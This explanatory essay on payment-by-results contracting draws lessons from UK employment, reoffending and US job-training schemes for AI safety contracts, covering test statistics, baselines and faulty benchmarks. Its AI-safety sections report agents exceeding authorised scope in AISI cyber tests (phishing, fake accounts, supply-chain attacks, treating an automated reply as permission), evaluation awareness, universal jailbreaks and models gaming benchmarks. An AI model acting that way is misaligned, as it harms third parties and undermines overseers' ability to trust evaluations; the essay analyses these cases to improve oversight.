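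Referrals did fall, and scores rose on every contract. The department had promised bonuses for results at least 30% above the baseline, and the National Audit Office found that all 40 contracts, including the worst-performing one, would probably qualify in 2014–15. The bonuses would cost about £31 million, compared with £6 million under an accurate measure.

The inflated scores also protected bad contractors from termination for cause. In March 2014 the department gave notice to Newcastle College Group, which ran a contract in North Yorkshire. The department had compared contractors' results and costs and judged that the group was underperforming, but it could not show that the group had missed the contractual minimum. It therefore used a voluntary break clause, much like the American right of termination for convenience, and had to negotiate termination costs with the group. The group would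 also keep running the service for another year while the department found a replacement.

The National Audit Office recommended that in future contracts the department follow groups of people who joined at the same time, so that falling referrals could not raise the score. It also recommended that the department be able to end a contract at no cost if a contractor did much worse than the others.

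Payment by results saved the government some money. The department had expected 418,000 people to reach the three- or six-month mark by March 2014, but 296,000 did, 29% fewer. It paid £1.4 billion instead of £1.7 billion, a drop of 19%. Spending fell proportionally less than the number of successes because the department owed joining fees regardless of results, so the cost of each success rose from £4,074 to £4,650.

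### The Peterborough social impact bond

The Peterborough scheme, which began in 2010, had a much better baseline. It was the world's first social impact bond, in which private investors pay for a service and the government repays them only if it works. Social Finance, a not-for-profit intermediary, raised £5 million from trusts and foundations, according to the Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*. The money funded the One Service, which offered mentoring and other support to men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year.

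The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* describes a scheme in which investors would be paid if reconvictions in the year after release fell by 10% in any one cohort of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5% across all the cohorts. Both reductions were measured against similar men from other prisons.

Joining the One Service was voluntary, but every eligible man counted towards the result, so the service could not improve its score by working only with the most willing. The measure also counted reconvictions rather than men reconvicted. The service therefore still had a reason to help a man with a long record, because it got credit if he was reconvicted twice instead of four times.

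#### How the comparison group worked

Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, the independent assessment of the first cohort, found that men leaving Peterborough had committed an average of 32.6 previous offences, compared with 37.6 for men leaving other prisons. The Peterborough men were less likely to reoffend even without the service, so a simple comparison with other prisons would have overstated the service's effect.

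The assessors dealt with this through propensity score matching. Using 28 variables, including age, ethnicity, criminal record and type of offence, they estimated the probability p that a given man would have left Peterborough rather than another prison:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₈x₂₈))

Each x is one of the man's characteristics, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. The assessors then matched every Peterborough man with ten men from other prisons who had nearly the same p. After matching, the Peterborough men averaged 32.2 previous offences and the men from other prisons averaged 32.1. The assessors had no reconviction data while they built the groups, so they couldn't choose matches to produce a particular result.

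The 936 Peterborough men in the first cohort had 1,330 reconvictions, an average of 1.42 each. The 9,360 men in the comparison group averaged 1.55. The reduction was therefore

(1.55 − 1.42) / 1.55 = 8.4%

This was too small for an early payment. About two dozen fewer reconvictions, out of 1,330, would have been enough.

The second cohort achieved 9.7% and just missed the 10% threshold as well. But the two cohorts together achieved 9.0%, which passed the 7.5% test, so the investors got their money back with a return of just over 3% a year. A third cohort received the same support for an ordinary fee, because the government was introducing compulsory supervision for all short-sentence prisoners, which would have duplicated the service and changed what happened to the men in the comparison group.

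#### How reliable the result was

Matching can only correct for recorded differences. The campaign site Straight Statistics objected early on, in *Peterborough Prison*, that the organisers had picked the prison deliberately and had not assigned prisoners to the service at random. A trial run gives this worry some support. The assessors had tested their method on men released in 2008, before the service existed. Jolliffe and Hedderman report that the Peterborough men averaged 1.64 reconvictions, about 4% fewer than the 1.71 for their matches, and say the difference may have been chance.

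The measurement was also imprecise. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, repeated the analysis using only the prisons that appeared in both cohorts' comparison groups. He estimated a reduction of about 7% for the first cohort, with a confidence interval from a reduction of about 17% to an increase of 3%. He and a colleague had earlier tried to reproduce the official 8.4% and got 2.6%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

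Small choices about whom to count could affect the measured result more than the service did. Under the original rule, a man who left another prison and later left Peterborough counted as a Peterborough case. Men who return to prison that often tend to have more reconvictions, so the rule worked against the service, and the ministry changed it for the second cohort. Dorsett estimated that cohort's reduction at 6.7% under the old rule and 12.7% under the new one. If a contract paid early for a 10% reduction, only the new rule would lead to a payment. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant, and because Dorsett used a different set of prisons, his figures do not replace the official ones.

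The parties also disagreed about the raw data. The prison had given Social Finance some wrong information, so the service supported 42 men who did not qualify and missed 41 who did. Social Finance wanted to count the men it had been told about, while the ministry thought Social Finance should have dealt with the error. The assessors advised against including the 42 but declined to rule on the 41, which they considered a contractual matter. Agreeing the sample and obtaining usable data took 11 months.

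The bond probably paid for a real improvement, but the evidence is too weak to be confident of that. Even with a carefully built comparison group, independent assessors and more than 1,000 reconvictions to count, the evaluation could not measure an effect of this size precisely.

### Job training in the United States

In 1982 Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act, which funded local centres to train disadvantaged adults and young people. Centres could receive extra money for meeting performance standards, such as one for the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme.

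The centres had some freedom to decide when a trainee officially left. Suppose that the standard is 60% and that 100 people have finished their training, of whom 55 have jobs. If the centre reports all of them, it scores 55% and gets no award. If it keeps ten of the unemployed trainees on its books until the following year, it reports 55 out of 90, or 61%, and passes. A centre that is doing well has the opposite temptation. With 75 out of 100 in work, it can afford to clear out another 25 unemployed trainees left over from earlier, still score 60%, and start the next year with a cleaner list. (The numbers are invented, but the method is the real one.)

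In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) tested whether this gaming was harmless bookkeeping or took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They found that it had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal, meaning that trainees got less out of the programme because of how the centres pursued their awards.

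The same economists developed a more general way to detect this behaviour, which is usually hidden from outsiders. *A General Test of Gaming* compares how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after rewards for it begin. If it follows the goal less closely afterwards, people are probably trying to improve the measure instead of achieving the goal. Their data from a public-sector organisation fitted this pattern.

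Even an honestly reported employment rate was a poor measure of what the training achieved. For example, 80% of one centre's trainees might find work, when 78% would have done so without training. At another centre, 50% might find work, when only 35% would have done so otherwise. The second centre's training raises employment by 15 percentage points and the first's by only 2, but the first centre gets the award because its employment rate is higher.

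Researchers could check for this problem because the National JTPA Study had randomly assigned applicants either to the programme or to a control group. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003) reports that the offer of a place raised women's earnings by an average of $1,837 and men's by $1,599 over 30 months. It had no effect on the earnings of young people who had left school.

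In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith compared the short-term measures used to judge training centres with the training's long-term effects. The connection was weak, and sometimes a better score went with a smaller benefit. They also found that "cream skimming", which means enrolling the applicants most likely to do well anyway, had only a small effect on the programme's efficiency, although centres had a reason to do it.

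### What applies to AI safety

This evidence is most useful for AI failures that are common enough to count. A buyer can measure how often a model gives wrong answers, helps with a dangerous request or tries to access a system without permission. An evaluator can repeat these tests on the same model to get a more precise result, which the Peterborough assessors could not do with the same prisoners.

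Suppose a model fails 2% of the time and the evaluator asks 500 independent questions. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The measured rate will usually fall between 0.8% and 3.2%, so the model has a roughly even chance of passing a 2% threshold. With 20,000 questions, the usual range narrows to between 1.8% and 2.2%. The contract should say how many questions the evaluator must ask and what happens when the result is too close to the threshold to tell whether the model passed.

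The Work Programme's baseline was a forecast, and the contracts would have been easier to manage if they had said how to correct it. Newcastle College Group's case shows that a termination clause depends on the measure it refers to, so a buyer should test the formula on hypothetical results before signing. Under a relative standard, a department that buys models from two developers could move work to the safer one without proving that the other had breached its contract. This would be harder with AI than with job advice, because the British department had many replacement contractors to choose from, while very few companies make the most capable models.

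Timing is likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Peterborough's assessors waited 11 months for usable data about men whose release dates and criminal records were already on government computers. A developer can bring out several models in that time, a problem Anthropic had with its laboratory trials. The American training centres also show the risk of letting a developer choose which month's results to report.

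Catastrophic failures are different because a buyer cannot wait for enough of them to measure. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a contract cuts this to 0.5%. That would be a far larger improvement than anything the One Service achieved. But the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% (0.99¹⁰) without the contract and about 95% (0.995¹⁰) with it. After ten years without a catastrophe, the buyer would have almost no evidence of whether the contract had worked, and paying the developer a bonus would mostly reward luck.

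A buyer would also struggle to estimate the 1%, just as an insurer would. The British department had records from several earlier employment programmes and still seems to have got its early baseline badly wrong. The Ministry of Justice could test its method on men released two years before the bond began. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and there are too few similar developers to form a comparison group like the bond's 9,360 men.

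A contract about catastrophic risk therefore has to rely on a substitute, such as a test score. The American centres' employment rates were also a substitute, and they seemed sensible. Researchers could show how poor they were only because a randomised experiment had measured the training's actual effect. No one can run that experiment on an AI catastrophe, so a buyer could pay for results on a bad measure of safety for years without finding out.

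## What safety targets can a contract measure, and against what baseline?

The table ranks six possible safety targets from easiest to hardest to measure. The easier targets generally have less to do with whether anyone gets hurt.

| Target | Example of a term | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report each incident within 72 hours of discovering it | Incidents the developer never discovers |
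| Completion of agreed tests | Run tests A, B and C on the final version before release | How well the developer ran them, and the results |
| Security controls | Two people must approve any copying of model weights | Whether an attacker could get in anyway |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The model helps with at most 0.5% of requests in a test set | Persistent attackers, and whether the help is any use |
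| Unauthorised action by agents | Agents act outside authorised systems in under 1% of test runs | Situations unlike the test |
| Harm in the world | The model contributes to no serious injury | Near misses |

A buyer can check a reporting deadline with two timestamps, but the deadline covers only the incidents the developer notices. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents, notices five and reports all five within 72 hours. It has fully complied, yet the buyer has heard about only a quarter of the incidents. The developer also has a small reason to monitor its agents less, since it can't be late in reporting an incident it never found. To test detection, the buyer could stage a few incidents without warning and see whether the developer reports them. The contract would also have to define an incident carefully.

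Whether a developer completed a test is also a yes-or-no question, but a developer can complete a test badly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that an agent's measured capability changes with the amount of computing the evaluator lets it use, according to a summary on its blog. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could therefore set a small computing budget, unless the contract specified the amount.

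Security controls are harder to check because an auditor has to inspect the developer's systems, and they can fail even when all of them are in place. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software to detect attacks on each machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research systems in every run they completed. An auditor with a checklist would probably have approved much of that network. A real company might have resisted the attack better, because Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to the intrusion and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical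 reasons.

An evaluator can put thousands of harmful requests to a model quickly and cheaply. The resulting percentage describes an average request, but the buyer is worried about a determined attacker. AISI's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A model could refuse 99.9% of a fixed set of requests and then answer nearly all of them once somebody had found such a jailbreak. A contract could therefore add a second target, such as requiring that a team of expert testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours.

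Harm in the world is the hardest target to measure. Even where it is common enough to count, as with fraud, the buyer has to show that the criminal would have failed without the model. Unauthorised action is therefore probably the most useful target for contracts about agents, because it is close to the harm itself and, at present, common enough to measure.

### AISI's test of unauthorised action

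In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack into a cyber range, a controlled, simulated network that mimics a real one. It had given the agents live internet access to download tools, but some used it to target real people and organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) includes an account that attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to that account, Mythos 5's actions included setting up fake accounts and sending targeted phishing messages.

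AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network. But according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI lists this as a possible contributing cause. A developer whose contract forbade unauthorised actions would have had a decent argument that the instructions were unclear.

AISI then built a test of this behaviour, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put models into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and every tool, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with a model's help, ran each five times and stopped each run after 200 turns. AI judges scored the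 runs, and people checked the judges' work.

The most serious result was a complete supply-chain attack, in which the agent tries to slip malicious code into outside software that its target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

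These figures depend heavily on the test conditions. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in the public product. It had also asked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour, so 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra does this for ordinary customers. But some runs ended while the agent was stuck on an earlier step, such as opening a fake account, so a longer limit might have produced more attacks.

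A contract does not really set a target unless it specifies the wording of the instructions, because adding one sentence to them changed the result more than any of the statistical problems discussed below. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49.

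The contract also needs to say who can give permission. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. A developer could claim that these actions were authorised.

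OpenAI ranks the two newer models the other way round, reporting that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra had 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's flags included using a service credential to read Slack messages and bypassing a safeguard on a live system, which seem closer to office and software work than to a hacking contest. Both results could easily be right. If OpenAI had promised a customer that Astra would take fewer unauthorised actions than Sol, it would have met that promise on its own test but not on AISI's.

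### How many runs a target needs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The evaluator can afford that many runs on short questions, but perhaps not on long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 30,000 similar runs would cost about $5 million. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day if customers started a million agent tasks a day.

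A rule that allows no failures is also very hard for the developer to meet. A model that fails once in 20,000 runs fails half as often as the contract allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 30,000 runs. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000. The contract could allow two failures instead, but the evaluator would then need about 63,000 runs to establish the same limit of 1 in 10,000, and the model that fails once in 20,000 would still pass only 39% of the time.

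Comparing two models takes a different calculation. Suppose the old model fails in 6% of runs, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, and the developer promises to halve this. The number of runs needed for each model is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 750

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. AISI's 100 scenarios at five runs each make about 500 runs. That is easily enough to tell 29.2% from 6.3%, but 500 runs per model would miss a fall from 6% to 3% more than a third of the time. Rarer failures require far more runs, with about 235,000 per model needed to detect a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

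All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and five runs of one scenario are not. If a scenario tempts the model once, it will probably tempt it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With five runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, which is a guess, the divisor is 3, and 500 runs carry as much information as 167 independent ones. The margin of error around 29.2% grows from about 4 percentage points to about 7. In the extreme case, an evaluator could run 100 scenarios 300 times each and report 30,000 clean runs. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, that would be only 100 independent results, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.01%. The evaluator should generally spend its money on new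 scenarios before it repeats old ones.

More runs don't help if the test is unlike real use. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of tasks where it is stuck and in 0.01% of the rest. If stuck tasks make up half the test but only 1% of real work, the measured rate is about 5% and the true rate is about 0.11%. The buyer has to find out which tasks its staff will give the agent and use the same mix in the test.

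Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a similar error. Souly and colleagues think it may explain some of Astra's behaviour, since the model sometimes gave its targets being simulated as a reason to go ahead. It sometimes misread the clues, and once decided that a string was fake because it counted 63 characters instead of 64. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise from Sol to Astra came from evaluation awareness. In a different test, awareness might make a model behave better than it would in real use.

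### A sample target

A clause on unauthorised action might read:

> 1. The Developer will not supply a Model to the Buyer until the Model has passed this test. "Model" means the exact version that the Buyer will receive, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with the same safeguards switched on.
> 2. Evaluator E will write 3,000 different scenarios and keep them secret until the test is over. Each scenario will contain a task, a set of tools, a list of authorised systems and the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope."
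> 3. Evaluator E will run each scenario once, for up to 200 turns.
> 4. A run is a failure if the Model acts on a system that is not on the list, whether or not the action succeeds. An automated reply does not count as authorisation. Two human reviewers must confirm each failure.
> 5. The Model passes if its failure rate is below 1% at a 95% confidence level, which means 20 failures or fewer.
> 6. If the Model fails, the Developer may change it and ask for one retest, on 3,000 new scenarios.
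> 7. If a fault in the test could have changed the result, Evaluator E will correct the fault and rescore or repeat the test. This does not count as the retest.

These figures are also illustrative. If the true failure rate were 1%, the evaluator would expect 30 failures. Twenty is the most failures that would rule out that rate, because the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be less than 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.7% would also be within the contract's limit, but it would pass only about 47% of the time. A sensible developer would therefore aim for half the permitted rate, and the buyer should expect to pay more for the extra safety.

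The limit on retests matters because a bad model can pass by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has a little under a 4% chance of passing on a single attempt, and about a 30% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Keeping the scenarios secret makes them harder for the developer to memorise, but it also makes a bad scenario harder to contest. The evaluator could show the developer every run it scored as a failure, and then never use those scenarios again. Writing 3,000 scenarios that really differ may be the most difficult part. If one model wrote them all from one set of instructions, many could be versions of the same few situations, and the calculation above would be too generous.

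The 1% limit is also meaningful only for this particular test. The clause would require testing the model with its safeguards on, unlike AISI's tests, and a buyer could not take the limit from AISI's figures or OpenAI's. The buyer would first have to run the test on some existing models to see what rates they produce.

### Four baselines

The clause above uses a fixed level. The contract could instead compare the new model with the developer's previous one, with rival models, or with what people can do without AI.

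#### The previous model

The developer already has its previous model, so the evaluator can run it and the new model on the same scenarios in the same week. Any quirk of the test then affects both, though not necessarily equally. On AISI's test, all three OpenAI models would have passed a fixed limit as lax as 30%, although the rate rose with each release. Comparing each model with its predecessor would have detected the increase.

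If the baseline is the previous model's result, a bad model sets an easy standard for the next one. If the contract took Astra's 29.2% as its baseline, a successor that attacked outsiders in 25% of runs would count as an improvement. A developer would also have a reason to limit its improvement in any one year, because it would have to match that result the next year. The comparison works only if the test stays the same. Souly and colleagues improved their simulation after early testing, and they warn that rates from a separate set of scenarios, which lacked those improvements, are not comparable with their main ones.

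#### Rival models

Comparing a developer with its rivals indicates what is achievable, much as the other prisons did for the Peterborough bond. But the rivals may all be unsafe, and a developer that changed nothing could fall into breach because a competitor released a better model.

Ordinary buyers may also be unable to test rivals on equal terms. AISI could switch off Astra's classifiers because OpenAI cooperated, but a company that buys from one developer can usually test only the public versions of other developers' models. Published incident counts are a poor substitute for such tests. Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol's two are totals, which can't be compared fairly without the number of runs and the conditions for each model.

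#### People without AI

For weapons, the most relevant baseline is what an attacker could do without the model. A model that answers questions about viruses adds little danger if an attacker could succeed with a search engine. This baseline is by far the most expensive to measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

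The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If a contract had barred a model from doubling a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have shown whether the developer had complied.

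The researchers' sample would have been large enough for the success rates they had planned for, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

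Even the small trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory. The researchers paid participants by the hour, for almost 24,000 hours in total if everyone attended every session. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended, and the paper came out six months after the last session.

Two other details would have caused disputes under a contract. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so a buyer who measured progress instead of completion might have concluded that AI did help. The researchers also lowered the success threshold for the virus production task after the trial ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. This was scientifically defensible, but whichever party lost money from it would have objected.

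A group of people without AI is also an increasingly unrealistic baseline, and in a few years it may resemble hardly any real attackers. The researchers had to block AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries, on participants' devices and on the network, and four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally.

Human baselines are difficult to measure even for office work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When it updated its tasks in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the human data as coming from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers.

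#### A fixed level

A fixed level is the easiest target to enforce because both parties know the number when they sign. They can still choose a bad number, as the British government did with its early forecast for the Work Programme. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A buyer who had treated success on that test as a distant warning sign would have had to decide quickly how to respond.

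A buyer would probably do best to set a fixed limit on unauthorised actions and also run the previous model on the same scenarios. If the previous model's failure rate suddenly doubles, the evaluator has probably changed or broken something in the test. For help with weapons, a better baseline is how well people do without AI, but a buyer could rarely fund a trial to measure this under a single contract and would have to rely on research that somebody else had funded.

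### Faulty tests

Suppose a contract requires extra safeguards for any model whose time horizon is above 12 hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software contained a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve fits its results only if the 50% point moves to longer tasks. When METR (2026) removed the penalty, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A model measured at 12.5 hours could have dropped to 10. Its developer would have been in breach under the first estimate for supplying the model without the extra safeguards, but not under the corrected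 one.

Other reasonable choices move the figure even more. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours after the correction, but at 7 hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because a few careless mistakes on easy tasks would no longer have affected the shape of the fitted curve. A developer could thus get under the 12-hour limit by making its model more reliable. One of the method's main authors had warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of these measurements. Most of the alternative figures fall within the wide confidence intervals that METR publishes.

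Benchmarks with right and wrong answers can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs hidden tests on its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 good ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

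About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a contract that required 85% would put its developer in breach. A model that had seen the answers in training could still pass, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem details. The developer that took the most care to keep the benchmark out of its training data would be the most likely to fail.

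OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in the same article. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers counted 249. By then the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A contract that named SWE-Bench Pro would have needed a replacement benchmark and someone to choose it.

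These are tests of coding skill, where a broken question usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In a test of dangerous skills, the same fault would make the model look safer than it is, which would harm the buyer. Faults can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A developer that had promised not to release any model able to solve Zero Energy could reasonably have demanded another run.

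Scoring errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of runs and an AI judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. The measured rate is about 0.6%, six times the true rate, and a developer with a limit of 0.5% is in breach only because of the judge's errors. The sample clause therefore requires two people to confirm each failure. They should also check some of the runs that passed, since a judge can miss real failures.

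The evaluator should keep a full record of every run. METR could recalculate its old results because it still had the score for each attempt. A problem like Zero Energy's router is harder to fix because the evaluator has to rerun the test, possibly on a model that the developer has since replaced.

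## How can a developer meet a target without making its model safer?

Even a faultless test covers only part of what makes a model safe. A developer whose fee depends on the score has a reason to work on that part and neglect the rest. Economists explained this incentive decades ago in work on teachers, builders and prisons.

### Effort on the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the exams didn't cover.

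The model transfers easily to an AI developer. Let t₁ be its effort on a measured task, such as lowering its failure rate on test X, and t₂ its effort on an unmeasured one, such as looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for. The buyer pays

β + α(t₁ + ε)

where β is a fixed fee, α is the reward for each unit of measured performance and ε is random error in the test. The developer chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

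β + αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

Here C is the cost of effort, σ² is the variance of the test error, and r measures how much the developer dislikes risk. The unmeasured effort t₂ affects only C.

For a small numerical case, let the cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The third term raises the cost of effort on one task when the developer puts more effort into the other, as happens when the same engineers do both. The last term represents the developer's own reasons for doing safety work, such as its reputation. With these costs, the developer chooses t₁ = 4 + (4/3)α and t₂ = 4 − (2/3)α. Suppose a unit of measured effort is worth 1 to the buyer and one of unmeasured effort is worth 3.

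| Reward (α) | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest reward, the developer does half as much work again and the buyer gets a quarter less value. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for this kind of case:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more expensive as the developer does more of it, and C₁₂ how much effort on one task raises the cost of the other. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the top line is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½. Taken literally, this negative result means the buyer should pay less for a better score, but a developer can always fail a test on purpose, so the best practical reward is zero.

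If both kinds of effort were worth 1, the best reward would be ½ with a perfectly accurate test and ⅛ with a noisy one (say rσ² = 4). Small samples make test results noisier, which is another reason to keep the reward weak.

The effect of a stronger reward depends largely on whether C₁₂ is positive. If a monitoring tool that a developer builds to pass a test on unauthorised action also catches other misbehaviour, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward helps with both tasks. A filter that blocks only the phrases in the test helps with nothing else. A buyer usually can't tell from the score which one the developer has built.

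In the most extreme version of the model, the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the contractor can shift effort freely. Any reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, so a fixed fee is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. They acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and would void the deadline.

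In the model, pay rises steadily with the score, but a safety clause usually has an acceptance threshold. A developer just short of the threshold has a very strong reason to work on the test, while one comfortably above it has none. This probably makes the distortion worse for the developers whose safety is most in doubt.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two alternatives to a reward. The buyer can restrict what else the contractor does, for instance by forbidding the developer to move its safety researchers to other products. It can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one contractor and the rest to another. For example, a buyer could hold the developer to its target on the test and pay an outside red team a flat fee to look for dangers the test doesn't cover.

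### Savings that breach nothing

A flat fee removes the reason to chase the score, but it gives the contractor a reason to cut costs. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a prison itself and when it should pay a company to run it. The company can save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards. This may make the prison more dangerous without breaching the contract, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes a prison good.

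Let e be the money's worth of effort that the contractor spends on finding savings, c(e) the savings, and b(e) the resulting loss of quality. The contractor keeps going until

c′(e) = 1

which is the point where another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. The best stopping point for everyone together comes earlier, where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

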